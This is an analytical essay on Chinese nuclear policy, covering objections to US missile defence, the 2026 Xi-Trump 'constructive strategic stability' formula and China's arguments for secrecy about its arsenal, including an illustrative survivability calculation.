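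China kept objecting to Golden Dome after its relations with Washington improved. The News's *Russia, China in warning over return to law of the jungle* describes another Xi-Putin statement against it in May 2026, a week after Xi hosted Trump. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* quotes the two leaders as calling it "an obvious threat to strategic stability".

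The best American argument for limited missile defences is the threat from North Korea. At the 2017 dialogue, American participants told the Chinese side that North Korea's progress made a build-up of missile defences unavoidable, and that it would help to know what level Beijing would find unacceptable. The Chinese participants did not answer. This was a missed opportunity, because some number of interceptors must be small enough to leave China's ability to retaliate intact. Some Chinese participants were interested in looking for such a level, while others saw no sign that Washington was.

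A number might not have reassured Beijing for long, however. Chinese participants worried, with some reason, about an "open-ended architecture", one that Washington could keep enlarging. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, notes that the United States has since tested the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles, against a target like an intercontinental missile. If ships can do this job, Beijing can no longer work out how many interceptors it might face by counting those in Alaska and California.

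China's own missile defences make its position less consistent. The 2025 white paper describes them as motivated "exclusively by self-defense", much the same assurance that Beijing rejects from Washington. A Chinese official could fairly reply that a small Chinese system would hardly matter against the hundreds of American warheads at sea, but that argument would not apply to a large one.

Zhao also doubts that missile defence is the main reason for China's nuclear build-up. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hundreds of fixed silos are also not the cheapest way to counter interceptors. China could have invested more in manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys or launches from directions that American radars cover poorly. This is good evidence about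 the build-up, but it does not refute China's complaint about missile defence, which depends on the arithmetic rather than on Beijing's response.

### The case for putting trust first

Many Chinese officials and scholars think that technical agreements with Washington should wait until political relations improve. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. Technical measures, such as launch notifications, work only if each side trusts the other's basic intentions.
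2. Trust requires each side to respect the other's core interests, meaning the matters on which it will not compromise. For Beijing, Taiwan comes above all.
3. The two governments should therefore repair their political relationship first and agree on technical measures afterwards.

A commentator named Chen stated the first premise in Beijing Review (2011), while discussing the 2010 white paper. Chen said that transparency can increase mutual trust but "must be based on mutual trust", and rejected the Western view that military transparency has to come before confidence. If Washington announces a missile test, for example, a government that expects an American attack may wonder whether the announcement is a trick.

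Taken literally, Chen's view is circular, since transparency both needs trust and produces it. The problem goes away if trust and transparency can grow by degrees. A little trust permits a small disclosure, which builds enough trust for a larger one. That is a sensible account of how rivals learn to cooperate, but it gives no reason to put off the first small disclosure until political relations are good.

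According to Zhao, the second premise means to Chinese leaders that the United States should accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect its core interests. Xi and Putin made this a general rule in 2025, when they wrote that efforts to reduce strategic risks cannot be "sustainable and truly effective" while some participants encroach on the core interests of others. Beijing had already acted on this principle in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan.

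A war over Taiwan is probably the most likely way for the two countries to end up in a nuclear crisis, so a Chinese official may reasonably feel that launch notifications from a government that is arming Taiwan don't address the main danger. But Beijing decides what its core interests are and whether Washington is respecting them. An American negotiator could offer a useful technical measure and still not know what Beijing would count as enough respect.

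Some people who favour talks also support this conclusion. Zhu (2024), who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, argues in *Talk, Talk, Talk* that a dialogue on strategic stability would build trust and prevent miscalculation. But Zhu also finds it "unimaginable" that the two governments would start one at a time of high tension, which is when it would be most urgent.

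Most American critics would attack the first premise. States that trust each other have little need for hotlines or launch notifications, and governments invented these measures for enemies. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months after nearly going to war over Cuba. Each had to believe only that the other also wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, not that it was well-meaning. Some measures also let each side check the other's honesty. If Moscow announced a test from one site and launched from another, American satellites would notice within minutes.

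China has signed agreements of this kind with rivals too. The 2010 white paper lists agreements with India in 1993, 1996 and 2005 on keeping the peace along their disputed border, where the two countries fought a war in 1962. The hostility continued, and in June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a brawl there, but they fought with clubs and stones and did not use guns, as the agreements required. This suggests that confidence-building measures can limit violence even between countries that do not trust each other.

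One Chinese reply is that the Cold War is the wrong model. At the 2017 dialogue, Chinese speakers described the American-Soviet relationship as openly adversarial and based on mutual assured destruction, and said that China's relationship with the United States was vastly different. This implies that copying Cold War arrangements would mean accepting the role of an enemy. That may explain some of the distaste for these arrangements, but it does not show that they would fail. The contrast with the Cold War was also easier to draw in 2017 than in 2025, when Xi put his name to a statement accusing other nuclear powers of seeking "strategic invulnerability".

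A better reply is that China asks for trust partly because it lacks a secure balance. When American and Soviet leaders signed most of their agreements, each side could already retaliate, so neither needed to trust the other's intentions. The essay on China-US Focus calls for stability between China and the United States to rest on mutual vulnerability that both sides acknowledge. As long as Washington refuses to acknowledge it and keeps working on damage limitation, Beijing has to rely more on American goodwill than Moscow did.

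This reply is strongest for measures that help an attacker find or count Chinese weapons. It does little to explain reluctance about a hotline, which doesn't reveal where the weapons are or how many exist.

Chinese experts have also seen technical cooperation fail. Li recalls that in the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. Washington invited the Chinese to its Nevada test site in return, then withdrew the invitation. According to Li, this left Chinese organisers constantly worried that Washington would obstruct reciprocal cooperation again. An exchange programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. This history supports the claim that political suspicion can destroy technical work. But China opened its test site to the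 Americans only a few years after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and the American sanctions that followed, so cooperation could evidently begin without good political relations.

The argument that trust must come first also counts against China's own favourite proposal, a treaty on mutual no first use. Beijing sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft in 1994 and called for such a treaty again in July 2024. A no-first-use pledge depends on intentions even more than a hotline does, because nobody can check it until a war begins. Mistrust is therefore a stronger reason to delay the treaty than to delay launch notifications. According to FAS, American experts doubt China's pledge partly because the Soviet Union made a similar one, and its plans turned out after the Cold War to include using nuclear weapons first. China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is some evidence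 of sincerity, but Americans worry that it could change quickly.

### Who uses "strategic stability"

Beijing prefers to speak of balance and trust, but it also uses the term "strategic stability". The 2025 white paper uses "global strategic stability" alongside "strategic balance and stability" and "strategic mutual trust", and China's 2021 position paper on military AI also pairs mutual trust with balance and stability. In such documents, officials usually speak of stability in the world as a whole, not between China and the United States.

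Specialists have used the term more freely. Saalman (2011), in *U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, observed that Chinese discussion of strategic stability had traditionally reflected a concern for maintaining balance and had recently widened to include nuclear terrorism and disarmament. In 2024, Zhao wrote that many Chinese nuclear experts had largely accepted the Western meaning, but that China's political leaders never had.

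At times, Chinese participants have been keener on the term "strategic stability" than Americans. Li reports that in 2001 the new Bush administration asked for strategic stability to be taken off the agenda of a long-running unofficial conference in California. In 2017, Chinese speakers at the Beijing dialogue proposed a public joint statement on strategic stability and regular talks on it between foreign and defence officials. Cossa and colleagues explain this interest by noting that most of the Chinese seemed to understand that the phrase was the closest Washington would come to admitting mutual vulnerability.

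The same year, Zhu recounts, Chinese officers went further in talks with the American military and proposed a dialogue on strategic stability that would also cover politics, economics, science and technology. The Americans refused because they wanted to keep to the narrow meaning of the term.

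## The 2026 formula of "constructive strategic stability"

In 2017, American officers refused to discuss strategic stability in a broad sense that included politics and economics. In 2026, the White House accepted the phrase in a sense close to that one.

On 14 May 2026, in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing, Xi told Trump that they had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This formula was to guide relations "over the next three years and beyond", roughly the rest of Trump's term and after, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi added the word "constructive" and a definition to "strategic stability", a term the US government had already adopted that February, as Junmin Wang (2026) notes in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

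How far Trump accepted the formula is less clear. According to the ministry, he praised Xi warmly and promised to make relations "better than ever before", but did not use the phrase. The strongest evidence that he accepted it is a White House fact sheet released three days later, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which repeated the formula and added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity".

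### What Xi and Wang Yi said it means

Xi named four kinds of stability. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained them to reporters the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026):

- **Positive stability**, with cooperation as the mainstay. Wang said that neither economy could cut the other out or prosper without it.
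- **Healthy stability**, with competition "within proper limits". Wang accepted that big powers compete but said competition should not define the relationship or become a zero-sum game.
- **Constant stability**, with manageable differences. Policy should be continuous, Wang said, and relations should not go up and down like a roller coaster.
- **Lasting stability**, in which both sides can expect peace. A conflict would have consequences that "no one can bear".

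Wang attached a "bottom line" to the last of these, which contains most of what Beijing wants from Washington. Under it, both sides must respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development, and must abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982. In the communiqués, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, recognised the government in Beijing and said it intended gradually to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Washington has always made that reduction conditional on peace in the Taiwan Strait, and it still sells arms to Taiwan.

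Wang did not say what the proper limits of competition are. The phrase "right to development" presumably alludes to American export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

The formula also sounds more tentative in the English translation than in Chinese. The ministry's English text calls it a "new vision", while the Chinese text, reproduced in Sinocism's *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus*, calls it a 新定位 (*xin dingwei*), or "new positioning". A positioning is the official label Beijing gives to its relationship with another country.

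### The two governments' texts

The American and Chinese accounts of the May summit have little in common apart from the phrase itself.

| | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The White House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the relationship | Three communiqués, core interests, each side's political system | Fairness and reciprocity |
| Main result | The formula itself | New boards for trade and investment |
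| Taiwan | The "most important issue" | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons | Iran | Iran and North Korea |

Xi had warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Fox News reported that the White House left Taiwan out of its earlier summary of the talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy had not changed. Wang told reporters of an "impression" that Washington did not accept Taiwan moving towards independence.

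The White House's silence on Taiwan may mean that the two sides had agreed nothing about it, though Trump talked about it freely on the way home. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, despite President Reagan's assurance to Taipei that Washington would not discuss them with Beijing. Trump was also holding back an arms package worth up to $14 billion, and said that its approval "depends on China". This probably mattered more to Beijing than a sentence in a fact sheet, although Trump could still approve the sale.

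The two presidents restated the formula when Xi visited Washington in September. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged Trump to "turn this vision into action" and to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which has the same title as the account of the May talks. Over tea the next day, the two agreed that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The White House had used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May, and "respect" was new.

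Wang Yi then gave "respect", "fairness" and "reciprocity" a Chinese meaning in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Respect covers territorial integrity, social systems and core interests. Fairness means settling differences by consultation and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity means neither country stands above the other or bullies it. Beijing had accepted the American condition but defined it as something quite different from balanced trade.

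The White House kept its own emphasis in the title of its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which leaves out "respect". The fact sheet again omitted Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, saw more personal diplomacy than public breakthroughs at the summit.

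### A doctrine, a demand or a way to manage crises

Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, argues that after the May summit Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine. Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the doctrine to be a set of rules for American conduct, under which the United States should respect China's core interests, stop treating the relationship mainly as a competition and keep disputes within limits that Beijing accepts.

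Liu's best evidence is that the White House called the new boards of trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The trade board will handle only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave advanced chips, AI, military technology and Taiwan for some other forum. On this reading, Xi could accept buying American aircraft and soybeans if China gained time and recognition in return.

Others think Beijing's aims were more immediate. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade-war truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Chinese state media rejected this kind of suspicion, with Xinhua's commentary *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) insisting that the new relationship was "not an expediency". Beijing could easily have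 wanted both a lasting doctrine and temporary relief from US pressure.

Liu's account fits the texts well, but Washington has accepted little of the doctrine. The White House adopted the phrase but none of Xi's four definitions or Wang's bottom line. An analyst writing in the German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* doubts that the phrase means much to the American public beyond vague reassurance.

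Christopher Nye is more suspicious in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* (2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Nye sees the formula as China's old principle of non-interference applied to strategic competition. Each side keeps to its own course, which in practice means that Washington holds back while China continues to build up its economy and armed forces. Beijing can then present any new tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach.

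Nye also calls the formula a downgrade from Beijing's earlier labels. In 1997 the two countries agreed to build a "constructive strategic partnership". After the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and a collision between military aircraft in 2001, Beijing dropped the word "partnership", and the two governments restored it only in 2011. Xi then proposed a "new type of major-country relations" in 2013, which Washington never endorsed. The 2026 label is the first based on stability alone.

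Nye finds the same vocabulary in other strained relationships. Xi told the Japanese prime minister in October 2025 that China wanted "constructive and stable" relations, and a week later the two governments were quarrelling about Taiwan.

The argument about non-interference is convincing because Wang's bottom line comes close to defining non-interference. The evidence for a downgrade is weaker. Beijing also called its partnership with the European Union "stable" and "constructive" in 1998, just before relations improved, so the words may mark the start of better relations as well as a decline. Xi's first kind of stability is about cooperation, and *China, US set out new vision for ties* (Cao, 2026) quotes him telling Trump that the two countries "should be partners, not rivals".

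The formula's agreed standard makes it easier for Beijing to accuse Washington of bad faith, though Beijing has never needed a formula to do so. It suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in July 2024 without one. Washington can use the standard too, for instance by objecting that Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports exceed the proper limits of competition.

In *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University offer the interpretation closest to American usage. They trace the term to preventing war between nuclear powers and say it later widened to include crisis management and arms competition. For China and the United States, they take it to mean communicating regularly to stop disagreements from escalating and crises from getting out of control. They suggest cooperation on the risks of military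 AI and hope that some of the work done in unofficial talks can move to official ones.

An American risk-reduction specialist could accept nearly all of this. Sun and Zhang also call the formula the first substantive consensus on the overall nature of the relationship, but they overlook the labels both governments accepted in 1997 and 2011. Their essay is better evidence of what some Chinese scholars hope to do with the formula than of what Xi meant by it. Neither Xi nor Wang mentioned crisis management when defining the formula, though Xi called for better use of military channels.

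In July, the Chinese commentators Wang Peng and Long Yushuai objected to the words the White House had added. In Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), they argue that Americans use "fairness" to accuse China of unfair subsidies and that Trump uses "reciprocity" to mean matching other countries' tariffs. In their view, Washington would set the standard and ask China to adjust to it. They also fear that Washington will reduce strategic stability to aircraft orders and farm exports, and will then think it can take risks over Taiwan without damaging the rest of the relationship.

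Their worry about mismatched expectations is reasonable, but the shared meaning they want is essentially the Chinese one. They complain that Washington revised the concept unilaterally, although Wang Yi had introduced China's own explanation in May by saying "This is how China understands it". They also concede that fully accepting the Chinese interpretation would require Washington to reverse much of its present policy by holding back on Taiwan, technology and its alliances. In September Beijing settled for less than they had asked. It accepted both disputed words, added one of its own and left each government to explain them as it liked.

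### Whether the formula concerns nuclear weapons

The official texts contain almost nothing about American or Chinese nuclear forces. The September outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mention nuclear weapons only in a line about Iran.

Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "denuclearization" in May and that Xi's response was "very positive", though nobody had committed to anything. Wang Yi did not mention this discussion in his briefing. An American official said in April that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats told *Arms Control Today* that they could not confirm a written proposal.

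Xi's four kinds of stability also leave out the conditions that the nuclear theory is about. Even if the two countries traded freely, managed every dispute and expected peace, an effective American missile shield would still make a first strike more tempting. The nearest thing to nuclear content in May was Wang's remark about consequences that no one could bear. That remark would apply almost as well to a conventional war between the world's two largest economies, so it is at most a hint of mutual vulnerability.

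Wang came a little closer in September by ruling out "unilateral absolute advantage". Chinese diplomats have long used similar words to oppose missile defence, as Yang Jiechi did in 2009. Wang did not mention weapons, but Chinese officials could use his wording to apply the formula to Golden Dome.

Beijing still uses "strategic stability" in its nuclear sense in other settings. Within a week of the May summit, Xi and Putin condemned Golden Dome as a threat to strategic stability and called the United States irresponsible for letting New START expire, as Kristina Lozinskaya notes in the Asia Society newsletter *China 5*. Xi therefore used the term for weapons when speaking with Putin and for the whole US-China relationship when speaking with Trump. Lu Yin had observed much the same of Chinese officials a decade earlier.

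Some practical steps followed the formula. In September the two sides agreed to set up the AI incident channel, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. In November China joined the three-way dialogue on nuclear risk reduction. None of these steps limits any weapon, but each could make a mistaken attack less likely.

The order of events fits the Chinese argument that better political relations should come before technical measures. But it is weak evidence for that argument, because the formula did not require these steps and both governments had other reasons to take them, particularly on AI. The formula itself has almost no nuclear content, and its main contribution may have been to make it easier for Chinese officials to attend nuclear talks.

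### What follows from using one phrase for two things

American nuclear specialists still use "strategic stability" in the narrow sense. The White House has never said that the 2026 formula means this, and in its texts the formula seems to mean something closer to calm trade relations. Beijing therefore has to deal with two American meanings as well as its own.

If Trump approved the arms package for Taiwan, Beijing would call the sale a breach of the formula. A specialist using the narrow definition would probably say that it left strategic stability between the two countries much the same, because most of the package is air- and missile-defence interceptors that could not protect American cities from Chinese missiles. If Beijing then suspended nuclear talks, as it did in 2024, the specialist would accuse China of harming strategic stability, and both accusations would be correct under the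 definition each side uses.

The mismatch helps Beijing more than Washington. If China built several hundred more warheads, Americans would see damage to arms-race stability, but the formula contains nothing about arsenals that they could cite against China. Beijing can object to Golden Dome either in the nuclear terms it uses with Moscow or as an attempt to gain absolute advantage. The duty to respect core interests formally applies to both sides, and Washington could name its own, such as its alliance with Japan, but in May and September its requests were mostly about trade.

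Nong Hong (2026), in *Xi-Trump summit*, expects Taiwan, export controls and sanctions to be among the first tests of whether the formula has any practical effect. By September the two governments were still taking targeted actions against each other, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington*, although relations had become more predictable.

The double meaning would be most dangerous in a crisis. If Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan, Beijing might announce that Washington had "destroyed strategic stability". It might mean only that the political relationship had collapsed, but American planners might conclude that Beijing feared for its nuclear forces and was preparing to use them. Washington could be misunderstood just as badly if it said it remained committed to strategic stability. It might mean that American forces would not attack China's missiles, but Beijing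 might take the statement as a promise to abandon Taiwan, or as a lie.

One argument for leaving the phrase vague is that the two governments have lived with differences over Taiwan since the 1972 communiqué. Liu calls the ambiguity "mutually useful". But in the communiqué each side stated its own position in a separate paragraph, so both knew where they disagreed. The 2026 formula gives them the same words with no agreed record of the disagreement. Even without a shared definition, negotiators discussing nuclear forces could avoid much of the danger by naming the specific act they mean, such as an attack on early-warning satellites, instead of using the phrase.

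## The argument that transparency helps the stronger side

China has never published the size of its nuclear stockpile, and its officials say it should not have to follow the same transparency rules as the United States. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, repeated this at the United Nations on 16 October 2026, saying that no single template for nuclear transparency suits every country and that each should decide what to disclose based on its own security (Xinhua, *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策*, 2026).

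Many Chinese scholars defend this position by arguing that equal transparency has unequal effects. In steps, the argument is:

1. A small nuclear force can survive an attack partly because the attacker is unsure how many weapons there are and where they are.
2. Disclosure removes some of that doubt and makes a successful first strike easier.
3. A large force loses little by disclosure, because enough of it would survive even if the attacker knew every location.
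4. If both sides disclose the same facts, the weaker one therefore gives up much more security.

In a chapter on nuclear transparency in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Wu Riqiang describes Chinese scholars making this case to Americans. They say that the United States could publish its exact number of weapons without weakening its deterrent, while China would make its own force easier to destroy by doing the same. Most of them conclude that stronger countries should disclose more. In 1993, Peng Qingyuan, a Chinese legislator, told an international conference of parliamentarians that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals were obliged to go first.

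The United States disclosed the size of its arsenal first, announcing in May 2010 that it had 5,113 nuclear weapons, down from more than 31,000 in 1967. In *Transparency Conceals Fear*, Teng (2010) saw the demand for Chinese openness as a sign of American anxiety about China's military modernisation. Teng wrote that countries with few nuclear weapons always stay vague about them to keep them reliable, and that China would be no exception.

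### Why doubt protects a small force

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. To support the idea that even a small doubt can deter, Wu quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, as saying that only a "kill rate very near 100 per cent" would make anyone safe from thermonuclear weapons.

China depended on this doubt because it had no assured way of retaliating. Wu lists four things that would provide one: a very large arsenal, a very quiet submarine always on patrol, silo missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, or mobile missiles that never stop moving. In 2013 China had about 240 warheads, its submarines were noisy, and its mobile missiles stayed in garrisons during peacetime.

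Crews therefore put great effort into hiding. When they learned that a foreign satellite was about to pass overhead, they stopped their launchers and covered them. They could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so an attacker that knew all the sites could in theory disable missiles it had never found. This helps explain why Chinese officers might treat even a map of empty launch sites as a military secret.

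Hiding mobile missiles can work well. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But Wu warns against expecting China to do as well, because American intelligence watches Chinese nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's missiles.

The third premise, that a state with a large force can safely be open about it, fits the Cold War record. Under their arms-reduction treaties, Washington and Moscow gave each other the numbers and coordinates of their strategic weapons and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Neither could destroy the other's whole force, so knowing where the weapons were was of limited use.

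The argument applies to vulnerable forces more than to small ones. Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China, but Wu notes that they can publish more because each keeps at least one quiet submarine at sea. An enemy that knows how many missiles the submarine carries still can't find it. The argument would apply less to China if Chinese submarines became quiet enough. Later, in 2021, even the British government stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles it deploys, on the ground that ambiguity complicates an attacker's calculations.

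Strong countries also have secrets to protect, and a government's attitude toward transparency seems to depend a good deal on which of its own facilities would be inspected. Wu recalls that the United States pressed for on-site inspections during the negotiations to ban chemical weapons and nuclear tests, while China wanted more limits on them. After the talks, however, the US Senate attached restrictions to inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, and Chinese authorities and companies welcomed inspectors.

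### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and an attacker destroys each launcher it knows about with probability 0.95, independently of the others.

If each of a country's 20 known launchers has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack, one will survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A reckless leader might consider attacking at those odds.

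If the country had ten more launchers that the attacker did not know about, those ten would escape attack and retaliation would be certain. Publishing their locations would give the attacker 30 known targets and raise its chance of destroying every launcher from zero to about 21 per cent.

Secrecy can help even if the ten extra launchers do not exist. If the country has only its original 20, but the attacker thinks there is an even chance of ten more, the attacker will put its chance of escaping retaliation at 18 per cent instead of 36. This is how quantitative ambiguity works, and an honest count would remove the attacker's doubt.

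But a count is less damaging when the hidden launchers are real. If a country announced that it had 30 launchers and kept the locations of ten secret, an attacker that had found the other 20 would know it had missed ten, which should make an attack less tempting. The main danger is that an attacker who knows the exact count also knows when it has found every launcher.

A country with 300 known launchers could expect about 15 to survive. The chance that none would survive is about one in five million, so the country could publish every launcher's location and still deter an attack.

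Missile defence changes these results a great deal. In the last column of the table, the attacker's defences always stop the first ten warheads but no more.

| The country's launchers | Average number that survive | Chance of no retaliation without a shield | Chance of no retaliation with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 known | 1 | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 20 known, 10 hidden | 11 | 0% | 36% |
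| 300 known | 15 | About 1 in 5 million | 11% |

With the shield in place, the ten hidden launchers only return the small country to its original odds. The large country gets about five warheads through on average, but the attacker now has roughly one chance in nine of escaping altogether. A planner facing a shield of unknown size could therefore reasonably want both more launchers and more secrecy. Wu wrote in 2013 that once missile defences are involved, neither Chinese nor American leaders know how much uncertainty is enough to deter.

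One in five million is much too confident an estimate, because an attack on one tunnel entrance could trap several missiles and a single spy could reveal every hiding place. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's actual forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. Wu infers that China has a very low standard for an effective deterrent.

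### Transparency of intentions and transparency of numbers

Chinese officials deny that China is secretive about what matters most. They distinguish transparency of intentions (when and why a country would use nuclear weapons) from transparency of numbers (how many weapons it has and of what kind). In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office called the country's peaceful development, self-defence strategy and no-first-use pledge together the "most practical measure of transparency". Li Chijiang said almost the same in October 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* reads the white paper as a refusal to reveal more about China's capabilities or where it keeps them.

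A sensible reason for putting intentions first is that countries that aren't hostile to each other don't need to count each other's warheads. As Wu reports in Li and Zhao's book, Chinese scholars point out that the United States worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones.

The usual Western answer is that armed forces take years to change, while intentions can change quickly and may be misrepresented. Military capabilities therefore seem a better guide than promises for a defence planner. An American planner who knew that China had 50 missiles able to reach the United States could prepare for 50, whatever Beijing wanted that year.

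Each side also prefers the kind of openness that requires it to give up less. China gives up little by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first, because it doesn't plan to defend allies with them. The United States does, so it would give up much more by making the same pledge. Wu Xiaoming and Xu Weidi, two Chinese authors whom Wu cites, openly attribute the dispute over intentions and capabilities to the two sides' difference in strength.

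Critics say that China's pledge is not transparent. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the new era* calls it unverifiable because Beijing gives no precise details of how it implements the policy. Niu (2025), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, offers one reply in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, arguing that China has repeated the pledge so often, and promoted it so publicly in international meetings, that breaking it would harm China. This is true in peacetime, but if China were losing a war over Taiwan, embarrassment at the United Nations would probably matter little.

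China's practice of keeping most warheads apart from missiles is better evidence for the pledge, but Beijing could prove it to outsiders only by showing them something about its warheads and storage sites. Intentions and capabilities are therefore harder to separate than the official position suggests. This is also true of military AI, where a government can announce a rule without showing that its systems follow it.

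Beijing is also vague about some of its intentions. In the white paper, it said it was improving early warning and rapid response. The Arms Control Association points out that this falls short of confirming a US intelligence claim that China is developing the means to launch its silo missiles on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. China could state its policy on this without revealing where any of its mobile missiles are hidden.

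Officials are no clearer about how many weapons China thinks it needs. When reporters asked in June 2026 about an outside estimate that the arsenal was still growing, defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi replied that China keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security" (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026). Chinese experts were using the same phrase when the stockpile was less than half its present size. Wu acknowledged a decade ago that these experts gave only very general answers when asked what determined the minimum.

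### Does a bigger arsenal need less secrecy?

The case for secrecy depends on having few weapons or weapons that are easy to destroy, so China's build-up weakens it. In 2010 Teng wrongly predicted that China would not greatly enlarge its arsenal, because economic development would come first.

According to Wu's summary, Li Bin expected that as Chinese weapons became harder to destroy, their safety would come to depend on uncertainty about where they were (geographical ambiguity) instead of how many there were (quantitative ambiguity). China could then publish its total number of weapons while still hiding its mobile launchers.

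Chinese officials and scholars have two main replies. Li Chijiang told the United Nations that China's forces are still far smaller than America's or Russia's. Others say that American technology keeps reducing whatever safety China gains. In the Brookings essay, Li Bin mentions American efforts to track mobile missiles from space and to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific. Niu reports that leading Chinese experts think Washington was always able to counter China's earlier, gradual increases, and that the current leap is meant to make the arsenal survivable once and for all.

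These replies are good reasons for hiding launchers but weaker reasons for hiding the total. The second reply also implies that secrecy should eventually end, because China will have much less to fear from an honest count if the leap succeeds. No official has said when that point would come.

The official position has also changed very little while the arsenal has grown, so survivability is probably not the only reason for the secrecy. In 1991 China told the United Nations Disarmament Commission that transparency must not reduce any state's security, and its diplomats still use much the same argument. Wu blames some of the secrecy on inertia, citing the missile force's headquarters, whose address was still secret after two American defence secretaries had visited it. Yang Chengjun, another Chinese scholar, thinks that excessive secrecy shows a lack of confidence.

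### What outsiders have already found

In 2013 Wu wrote that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth and that disclosing their locations would weaken deterrence. In the summer of 2021, outside researchers found large fields of new silos in commercial satellite images.

Information about China's missiles has also leaked through routine local reports. Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao's book describes how local media in the southern city of Shaoguan reported in 2010 that municipal leaders had greeted a newly arrived army unit. Foreign analysts already knew the unit's number, so they learned from the report that a missile brigade had moved there. In 2014 an environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi province mentioned the DF-41 missile in a work report on its website, apparently the first official confirmation that the missile existed.

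Secrecy may annoy foreigners without protecting anything if they can find so much anyway. Li Bin accepts part of this objection and says that commercial satellites have made some kinds of concealment meaningless.

A Chinese planner could answer that an attacker needs to find all of China's nuclear weapons, not just most of them. In 2013 Wu already assumed that American spy satellites might see silos that the public could not, but an American president would still need to be confident that they had missed nothing. A photograph of a silo also doesn't show whether there is a missile inside. If China had 300 silos and had filled only 100, an attacker that could not tell which were full would have to strike all 300.

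The argument holds for the positions of mobile missiles, which change, and for which silos are full. But Beijing would now reveal very little by confirming where its silo fields are and how many silos they contain.

### Guessing at the worst

Secrecy also leaves foreigners to guess the size of China's arsenal, and some guess very high. When the Federation of American Scientists estimated about 240 Chinese warheads, Phillip Karber of Georgetown University believed there were 3,000, and Viktor Yesin, a Russian general, believed there were 1,600 to 1,800. Wu complains that such overestimates lead some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

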